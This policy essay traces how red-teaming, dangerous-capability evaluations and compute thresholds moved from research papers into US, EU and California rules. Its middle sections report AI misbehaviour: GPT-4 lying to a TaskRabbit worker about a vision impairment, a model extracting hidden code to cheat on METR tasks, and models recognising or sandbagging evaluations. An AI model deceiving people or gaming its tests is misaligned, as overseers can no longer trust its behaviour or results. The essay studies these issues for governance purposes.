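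International standards bodies began work on red-teaming later. They registered a project for a technical specification on 15 April 2025, according to the Serbian standards catalogue (ISS, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). It will cover definitions, risks, types of attack, and how to plan and carry out the tests. The executive order had been revoked almost three months earlier, so its mandate is unlikely to have been the direct cause. In August 2026 the German listing, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still showed an approved work item, meaning a document that a committee has agreed to write but has not published. ISO also lists a companion specification on testing text-to-text generative models, which builds on the unfinished red-teaming specification. A working group has prepared a draft of the companion, and Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* credits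 the proposal to Singapore.

American federal policy has meanwhile returned to voluntary arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which set up a framework that developers can choose to join. Those who join may face more probing government questions about their red-teaming results.

### The lag from each start date

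The table counts whole calendar months from the proposal by Brundage and colleagues and from the method of Perez and colleagues.

| End date | From the proposal, April 2020 | From the method, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First government text: voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 39 months | 17 months |
| Enactment in the United States: Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 42 months | 20 months |
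| Enactment in the EU: AI Act, June 2024 | 50 months | 28 months |
| Application in the EU, August 2025 | 64 months | 42 months |
| Enforcement in the EU for new models, August 2026 | 76 months | 54 months |

Perez and colleagues published their method more than halfway through the 39 months before the first government text. Dating the method to August 2022 instead, when Ganguli and colleagues described testing by people, would reduce each figure in the last column by six months. SB 53 is not in the table because it does not require red-teaming.

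If a method counts only once there is an agreed international standard for it, the lag is negative, because the law came first. In August 2026 the specification for red-teaming was still unpublished, although the European duty to conduct adversarial testing had applied for a year and the AI Act had been signed 26 months earlier.

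## Dangerous-capability evaluations: the shortest path from paper to government

Dangerous-capability evaluations entered policy much faster than red-teaming, which governments took up more than three years after Brundage and colleagues proposed it. A paper made the case for the evaluations in May 2023, and by the end of October a presidential order had defined a class of AI models partly by the harm they could help people do. The testing was still at an early stage, and outside researchers had tried it on GPT-4 only a few months earlier.

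### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI system could cause severe harm and what capabilities it would need to do so. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the separate organisation METR. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. A model that could do both might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down.

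The testers then break the threat into tasks. ARC's tasks included tricking a particular person with a fraudulent message, installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity, and hiring people for odd jobs through the website TaskRabbit. In one test, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. A model would need to complete many such small tasks in sequence to keep running on its own.

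The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A chatbot that only answers questions can't do much on a server, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. But ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of the tasks. Elicitation matters because a model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have it in a form the testers didn't find a way to bring out.

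A threshold is the result at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release. Thresholds were largely missing in 2023. ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating on its own, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no score that would have counted as dangerous.

The last step is deciding what to do with the model. OpenAI released it, although ARC had not tested the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning.

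Threats that involve a human need a different kind of test, one that measures how much the model adds to what the person could already do. For weapons, OpenAI's testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. The model sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy, but its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more mistakes. Even a perfect answer would not have supplied the materials and laboratory equipment, so the hours saved don't directly measure the danger.

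### Finding the start date

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, had already urged governments to measure AI capabilities systematically. They wanted early warning of risks and opportunities, and suggested pilot projects such as competitions to find weaknesses in computer-vision systems. One example they wanted governments to follow was a NIST test that compared the accuracy of more than a hundred facial recognition systems across demographic groups. They predicted that without better information, governments would be surprised by new systems and make hurried, imprecise laws.

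Whittlestone and Clark's proposal resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation, but they expected governments to test products already on sale and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' private technology. Testing whether a model is safe to release requires that access. August 2021 is therefore a defensible date for the idea of monitoring AI capabilities, but too early for dangerous-capability evaluations.

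Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the full proposal in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They recommended testing both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own. A chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon would still count as dangerous if it were capable of helping, since users can bypass a refusal.

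"Model evaluation for extreme risks" explained where the tests fit into a developer's work. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models for warning signs. It repeats the tests at intervals during training, when a bad result could justify a pause, and again before release. Testing continues after release because users find new applications and developers add new tools. The developer also gives outside researchers and auditors access and reports the results to regulators.

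This was a plan for a system of tests, most of which did not exist. Soon afterwards, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from ARC's former evaluation team, developed the GPT-4 work into a method for testing whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. The version usually cited dates from December 2023, but the team announced the report on 1 August, according to *METR (org)*, a forum listing on GreaterWrong. In March 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presented a broader set of tests, covering persuasion, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about itself.

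The proposal date is therefore May 2023 and the method date August 2023. The GPT-4 tests of March 2023 came before both, which fits poorly with a scheme in which a proposal should come before its execution. But OpenAI described those tests in about a page, too briefly for anyone else to repeat them.

### How the idea entered official texts

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 already included red-teaming for several dangerous capabilities. Executive Order 14110 went further on 30 October, about five months after the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, by creating the category of "dual-use foundation model". The category covers large, general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use weapons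 of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The paper's rule of thumb also judged models by their abilities and assumed misuse. In practice, though, until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, a company's duty to report to the government depended on the amount of computation used in training, not on a capability test.

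The order also commissioned the tests that its definition required. It gave NIST 270 days to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had the same period to plan tools that would detect nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats in a model's output. Those tools had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, so the drafters evidently knew that tests could quickly become outdated.

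Two days after the order, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Around the same time, Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing advanced models, which gave officials a way to evaluate them without relying entirely on developers' accounts. The British institute later developed tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological threats, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*.

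Both institutes still exist, but neither has "safety" in its name. According to CSIS, Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the American centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It still needs the companies' consent to access their models.

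The EU AI Act made evaluation a legal duty in June 2024. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". According to CSIS, the safety and security chapter of the code of practice requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

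California left more to developers, who choose their own tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in a safety framework how it sets and assesses those thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can punish false statements about those risks.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives capability tests a role they lacked in 2023. It orders a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on its benchmark result, not the amount of computation. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model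 with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. Because the benchmark is classified, most outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

### What the laws kept and what they dropped

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities. The table sets seven of them beside the main risks in three official texts.

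| Risk | Capabilities in the 2023 paper | Executive Order 14110 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons acquisition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber-offence | Yes, if automated | Yes | Yes, with little human oversight |
| Loss of human control | Deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation | Yes, through deception | Yes | Yes |
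| Large-scale manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation, political strategy | Not named | Yes | No |

The other two capabilities are long-term planning and building new AI systems. The laws do not give them their own headings, probably because neither is a harm in itself. A model that plans well can help an architect, for example, and is dangerous only when it plans something harmful.

American state bills leave out persuasion. CSIS finds that they all cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most add loss of control. Only the European code also covers societal risks such as mass manipulation. American legislators may have had good reasons for the omission, since a dangerous ability to persuade is hard to separate from ordinary political speech.

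The threshold for harm also fell. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. A test designed to warn of the larger catastrophe could easily miss a smaller one that California's law covers.

Some of the paper's advice to policymakers has been adopted less widely than its list of risks. It suggested that governments track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside testing, mandate external audits and make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. Governments adopted the first two suggestions, which were less demanding, within months, through the executive order and the testing institutes. Mandatory outside evaluation remains in only some of the texts. New York's legislators removed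 a ban on deploying high-risk models from their bill before it became law, and SB 53 has no such ban.

### Company policies as a halfway stage

Companies introduced their own policies after the paper appeared and before the statutes passed. Shevlane and colleagues had advised developers to write internal rules for conducting evaluations and responding to the results. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, four months after the paper, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks.

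These documents supply the threshold and decision that were missing from the GPT-4 tests. In a framework of this kind, a company promises that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will have certain protections in place before it goes further. The company can make this promise before anyone knows when a model will reach the threshold. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on the promise, because the burdensome measures apply only if the danger arrives.

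The Seoul commitments of May 2024, a year after the paper, included a similar promise to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. SB 53 then made safety frameworks compulsory, which many companies already had. A 2025 Oxford study cited by CSIS found that company frameworks also closely matched the safety measures in the European code.

Adopting a framework is easier than carrying it out. Only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism, according to a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk. The organisation SaferAI gave the highest-rated company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. CSIS uses both results to argue for binding rules. Such ratings depend partly on what companies disclose, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes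 little will score badly.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The original version had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and plans for safety work. In March, METR, an outside group, published a review of one of these reports, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work.

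The rewrite exposes a weakness in building law on company policies. A company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival overtake it, which is a serious argument for making the promise to stop conditional. But a conditional promise protects the public less if the company can change the condition as it nears the threshold. SB 53 lets a developer revise the framework it publishes under the law if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

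Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic did hold back a model. It gave Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, only to selected organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model.

### Was the idea ready, or were its authors well placed?

The authors were well placed to influence policy. Of the 21 people who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, 13 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, three of the companies that signed the July commitments. Others came from research centres that advise governments, and Paul Christiano came from ARC. Another author, Bengio, later helped write the European code.

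People were also discussing the idea before the paper came out. Shevlane and colleagues thank participants in an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, both held in February 2023. Measured from those events, the executive order took eight months instead of five, which is still fast.

Connections alone can't explain the speed. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who was already at Anthropic in 2021, wrote that year's proposal and also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The proposal came 23 months before the July 2023 commitments, while the later paper came only two months before them. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 proposal was broader and less concerned with catastrophe, but similar people were making a similar case for measurement.

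By 2023, officials wanted a way to respond to advanced AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and CSIS describes safety as foremost in many policymakers' minds at the time. Testing products for danger was already familiar from medicines, cars and aircraft.

Technical readiness explains much less. Shevlane and colleagues described the system of outside evaluation as underdeveloped and warned that too much trust in test results could lead companies to release risky models. Three years later, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, still calls the modelling of AI threats "nascent" and finds that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. Lawmakers could write a definition or a reporting duty before a good test existed, but a ban on models above a certain score would have required one.

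### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

Language models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, in which case evaluators learn little about how the models usually behave. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In one study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of a test of its behaviour.

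*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to separate test prompts from the kind users send. For all six models studied, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the models did contain information that distinguishes the two. A score of 0.7 still leaves many errors, and a probe can't show that a model uses this information to behave differently. But the ability to tell the prompts apart seems to increase with model size, so the problem is unlikely to go away by itself.

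A model could deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which would make a failed task even less informative than it was for GPT-4. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw this in 2023, when they listed the ability to recognise a test as a dangerous capability and recommended that researchers also study a model's internal workings, which are harder to fake than its answers.

A test can also become too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. To keep up with better models, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and increased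 the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours (under two working days to more than five working years). METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

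METR nevertheless concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. METR also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and advised the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

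The rules can accommodate some of this without being amended each time researchers find a better method. "State of the art" in the AI Act means that a provider can't rely indefinitely on a test that was good in 2024. The code calls for signatories to use up-to-date elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. California requires developers to follow a published framework but leaves them free to replace an outdated test. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to maintain their benchmark as well as develop it.

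These laws are less well equipped for periods when no good evaluation method exists. Article 55 requires protocols that are both standardised and up to date, but standardising a protocol takes years, and METR's new tasks stayed useful for only a few months. SB 53 requires a summary of a developer's assessments but sets no minimum for their reliability, so a developer could comply by summarising tests that are too easy for its newest model.

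Researchers have begun to propose assessing more than single models. METR (2025) announced periodic assessments of whole companies, which would combine capability tests with evidence from real-world use and information that the companies provide. Its later proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, adds reviews of a developer's internal incidents and of whether its own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. The Centre for Future Generations argues for intervening before training begins, because companies can lose control of a dangerous model that they never release, and later modifications can give a tested model new abilities. It says lawmakers should decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. Such a rule avoids the problem of unreliable tests, but it requires predicting a model's abilities, which is harder than measuring them afterwards.

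### The lag from each start date

The table counts whole calendar months from the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues and the method of Kinniment and colleagues.

| End date | From the proposal, May 2023 | From the method, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First government text: voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 2 months | −1 month |
| Enactment in the United States: Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 5 months | 2 months |
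| Enactment in the EU: AI Act, June 2024 | 13 months | 10 months |
| Application in the EU, August 2025 | 27 months | 24 months |
| Enactment in California: SB 53, September 2025 | 28 months | 25 months |
| Application in California, January 2026 | 32 months | 29 months |
| Enforcement in the EU for new models, August 2026 | 39 months | 36 months |

The negative figure depends on a close judgment about what counts as a method. If the brief account of the GPT-4 tests in March 2023 counts, the lag to the July commitments is four months. If a method has to cover several kinds of danger, as the tests by Phuong and colleagues did in March 2024, the lag is minus eight months, and the executive order also preceded the method. Starting from the 2021 proposal for monitoring would lengthen the lag to the executive order from 5 months to 26.

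Red-teaming took 42 months to reach the executive order and 50 to reach the AI Act. Dangerous-capability evaluations took 37 months less in each case. Both practices entered law through the same texts, so the difference comes entirely from when they were proposed, April 2020 for red-teaming and May 2023 for the evaluations, and not from how quickly legislators acted on them. Governments were just starting to write rules for advanced AI when the evaluations were proposed, three years after red-teaming.

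## Compute thresholds: a number adopted before its justification was worked out

In 2023 the United States government could describe what makes a model dangerous but had no reliable test for it, so Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which companies had to report. The fullest arguments for and against such thresholds were published in 2024, after the order took effect.

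### Why computation seemed a usable trigger

Researchers have found that as developers train a language model with more computation, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, falls in a regular pattern known as a scaling law. Models with lower loss usually do better on practical tasks, but their performance can improve suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training computation, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article.

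*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the argument for regulating by computation in three steps: computation correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. How much harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be determined from its training. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats computation as a less direct measure of risk than capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide.

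Computation makes up for this with practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check the amount without seeing the model's design or data. Evading the threshold is difficult because a developer that uses less computation with the same algorithm gets a worse model. Large amounts of computation are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists advantages that come from the hardware, including a concentrated supply chain and the ability to deny people access to chips. A government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than it can stop an algorithm from spreading.

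### Calculating a model's training computation

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

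Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model, released in July 2024, was trained with nearly four times the compute set by the European threshold and a little over a third of that set by the American one.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a model like Meta's would need 200,000 chip-weeks, or 20 weeks on 10,000 chips. Real training takes longer because chips never sustain their rated speed for weeks.

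The formula doesn't specify which parameters to count. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 3.6 × 10^24, which is below it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that the policies of the time did not clearly specify which count to use, and recommended including all the experts because the model's final performance depends on all of them.

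A similar question is whether to count work done after the main training run. A recital of the AI Act includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, known as pre-training, partly because outside companies often fine-tune a model many times and would have to recalculate each time. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and up to 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Even an extra 14% matters only for models near the threshold. It would take a model from 9 × 10^24 operations to just over 10^25, but it would make no legal difference to Llama 3.1 405B.

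### The research before the order

Researchers measured the growth of training computation several years before governments regulated it. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis of how quickly the computation used in the largest training runs had grown since 2012. In February 2022 Sevilla and colleagues published a larger dataset, in which training computation had doubled about every six months since around 2010. These publications described a trend that a regulator could use, but they did not propose a legal threshold.

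In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit described how a government could check whether developers were obeying rules on large training runs. Chips would record snapshots of a model's weights, and inspectors would compare these with the developer's account of the training. Shavit assumed that governments would want rules that applied above a certain scale, so March 2023 is a reasonable proposal date for compute thresholds. Enforcement methods don't usually come before the rules they enforce, but this one did, so a compute threshold already looked enforceable when officials began looking for a way to decide which models to regulate.

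In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, gave 10^26 operations as an example of where a regulator might draw the line. The paper didn't derive the figure from evidence that models become dangerous at that level. The legal analysis *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes the passage. July 2023 is the method date because the rule first had a number then.

Few other researchers were working on the question, so a drafter in the autumn of 2023 had very little to choose from. When Heim and Koessler reviewed the literature in 2024, they named only four works that suggested training-compute thresholds, two from 2023 and two from 2024. At least one other proposal set the threshold at 10^27, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

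### What the clauses say

Executive Order 14110 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations prevented developers from escaping the rule by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the order of the building blocks in proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models need much less computation, so many would never have come near the general threshold.

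The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but a provider can try to rebut this by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, using criteria that include the quality of its data and the number of its users.

California's SB 53 again sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning by the developer. It has no separate threshold for models trained on biological data. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, instead combined its compute threshold with a training cost of at least $100 million.

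At first, the cost test would have covered nearly the same models as the compute test. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that reaching 10^26 on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $69 million in computing time, or about $104 million after allowing for bugs and failed runs. But Heim and Koessler cite research in which computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine learning chips. On that trend, the cost of 10^26 would halve to about $52 million in roughly two years. The revenue test protects small companies more reliably because it doesn't depend on the price of chips.

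### Who chose the numbers

The public record does not show who chose 10^26 for the executive order or 10^25 for the AI Act, or what evidence they used. Hooker looked for a justification in the policies that had adopted a threshold by July 2024 and found none. She also found it "very hard to trace" how the idea had spread so quickly. She had a stake in the answer because she led the research division of Cohere, which develops AI models. But defenders of thresholds haven't produced a record of how the numbers were chosen either.

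The best documented reason comes from California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and later SB 53. He explained that a threshold of 10^26 excluded models that developers had already released and tested for highly hazardous capabilities. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news report, quotes his explanation and several others. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the metric had emerged "in good faith" before the executive order but was already becoming obsolete. Anthony Aguirre, whose organisation campaigned for the bill, said the general consensus was that the metric was "sort of the best thing we have".

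Wiener's reason explains why the threshold should be above existing models, but not why it should be 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the computation used to train GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 10^27 would also have excluded GPT-4. The drafters most likely wanted a round number above the training compute of the best models of 2023, and the research already contained one.

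By the same estimate, the European threshold was just low enough to include GPT-4, and it also included Google's Gemini Ultra. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler conclude that the Americans aimed at models above the frontier and the Europeans at models on it. Their reading would explain the tenfold difference, but they inferred it from the texts rather than from anything the drafters said.

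The two choices may not have been independent. Hooker quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said that the executive order's initial values had huge "signaling power", and she thinks they probably influenced the European negotiations. The order came about six weeks before the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. If she is right, one example in one paper may have influenced both the American and European thresholds.

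The biological threshold has the weakest support. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded 10^23 by a factor of six, and that it and similar models did not seem to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler, who defend the general threshold, were unsure whether a biological one made sense. They pointed out that researchers had not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and that data quality matters much more for these tools.

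### A defence and a critique that came late

Heim and Koessler first published their defence in May 2024, and Hooker posted her critique on 8 July. The table gives the time in whole calendar months from Shavit's paper, from the first use of the figure, and from the defence.

| End date | From the proposal, March 2023 | From the number, July 2023 | From the full defence, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
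| First government text and enactment in the United States: Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 7 months | 3 months | −7 months |
| Enactment in the EU: AI Act, June 2024 | 15 months | 11 months | 1 month |
| Application in the EU, August 2025 | 29 months | 25 months | 15 months |
| Enactment in California: SB 53, September 2025 | 30 months | 26 months | 16 months |
| Application in California, January 2026 | 34 months | 30 months | 20 months |
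| Enforcement in the EU for new models, August 2026 | 41 months | 37 months | 27 months |

The executive order came nine months before Hooker's critique, so its lag is negative when measured from the critique instead of the defence. The AI Act's positive lag of one month is misleading, because legislators had settled on 10^25 in the agreement of December 2023, five months before the defence appeared. Only California's legislature could consider both arguments when it chose its threshold, and it kept the executive order's number.

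#### Is a filter enough?

Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. She plotted two years of scores from a public leaderboard of language models. The best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%. Some small models easily beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

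This comparison is weaker than it looks because training computation depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers trained the large one on about 3.5 trillion. By the formula, the small model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and the large one about 4 × 10^24, a roughly fivefold gap. The comparison still supports Hooker's point, since the better model used much less computation. But both were well below 10^25, and neither was among the best models of its time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to this kind of evidence that, although smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation.

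Hooker also objects that two models trained with the same amount of computation count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler answer that the threshold should only be an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, with evaluations then determining which safeguards each one needs. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Regulators need a starting point and users are easy to count, even though a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous when it reaches 45 million.

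They accuse Hooker of lacking nuance about this function and of describing the existing rules inaccurately. They have a good case on the first charge. The executive order required reports from companies above the threshold but did not ban or restrict any model, so the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake mostly faced extra paperwork. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that registration has little downside compared with inaction. It adds that, until governments can evaluate AI risks well, thresholds based on computation and cost "may be the only tenable proxy available".

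The filter argument is much stronger for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it, because no one has to run the evaluation that would reveal the danger in a model below the threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission can classify such a model individually, but officials have to notice it first. SB 53 has no equivalent, so it does not cover a developer whose models all stay below 10^26, even if one of them could help someone build a weapon.

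Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little computation could pose significant risks, and they leave part of the problem to other laws. They still conclude that computation is the best metric available for an initial filter. In their comparison, capability tests are more closely related to risk, but a developer cannot run them before training, and it could choose easy tests or make its model underperform. "Effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computation to account for better algorithms, has no agreed method of calculation. Hooker recommends an index of several measures, which would be harder to calculate than computation and would require agreement on which tests to include and how much weight to give each.

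#### Does a threshold encourage evasion?

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers another reason to do more with less computation, and so speeds up the efficiency gains that undermine it. Heim and Koessler call efficiency gains natural progress and distinguish them from deliberate circumvention. This distinction doesn't help a regulator much, because the rule doesn't cover the model in either case. But computation already costs developers tens of millions of dollars per run, so a reporting duty seems unlikely to add much to their incentive to economize, except for a developer planning a model just above the threshold.

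Computation used after training is a more serious problem. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or generate many answers and select the best. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more computation in training. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the top of that range is above the American threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected these gains to remain limited, and suggested that regulators could lower a threshold by about a factor of ten as a safety buffer.

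By the following year this answer looked less secure. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation at the time of use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, which would threaten the whole approach. The effect has limits, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Adding this computation to the legal total would create a new problem because the amount depends on how each customer uses the model, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

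### How a fixed number ages

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the growth in computation used to train notable models at four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. If growth continues at five times a year, the number of years before the largest training run catches up with a threshold ten times higher is:

t = log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months. At fourfold growth, this takes 20 months. Both periods are shorter than the 26 months between the first appearance of the 10^26 threshold and the signing of SB 53.

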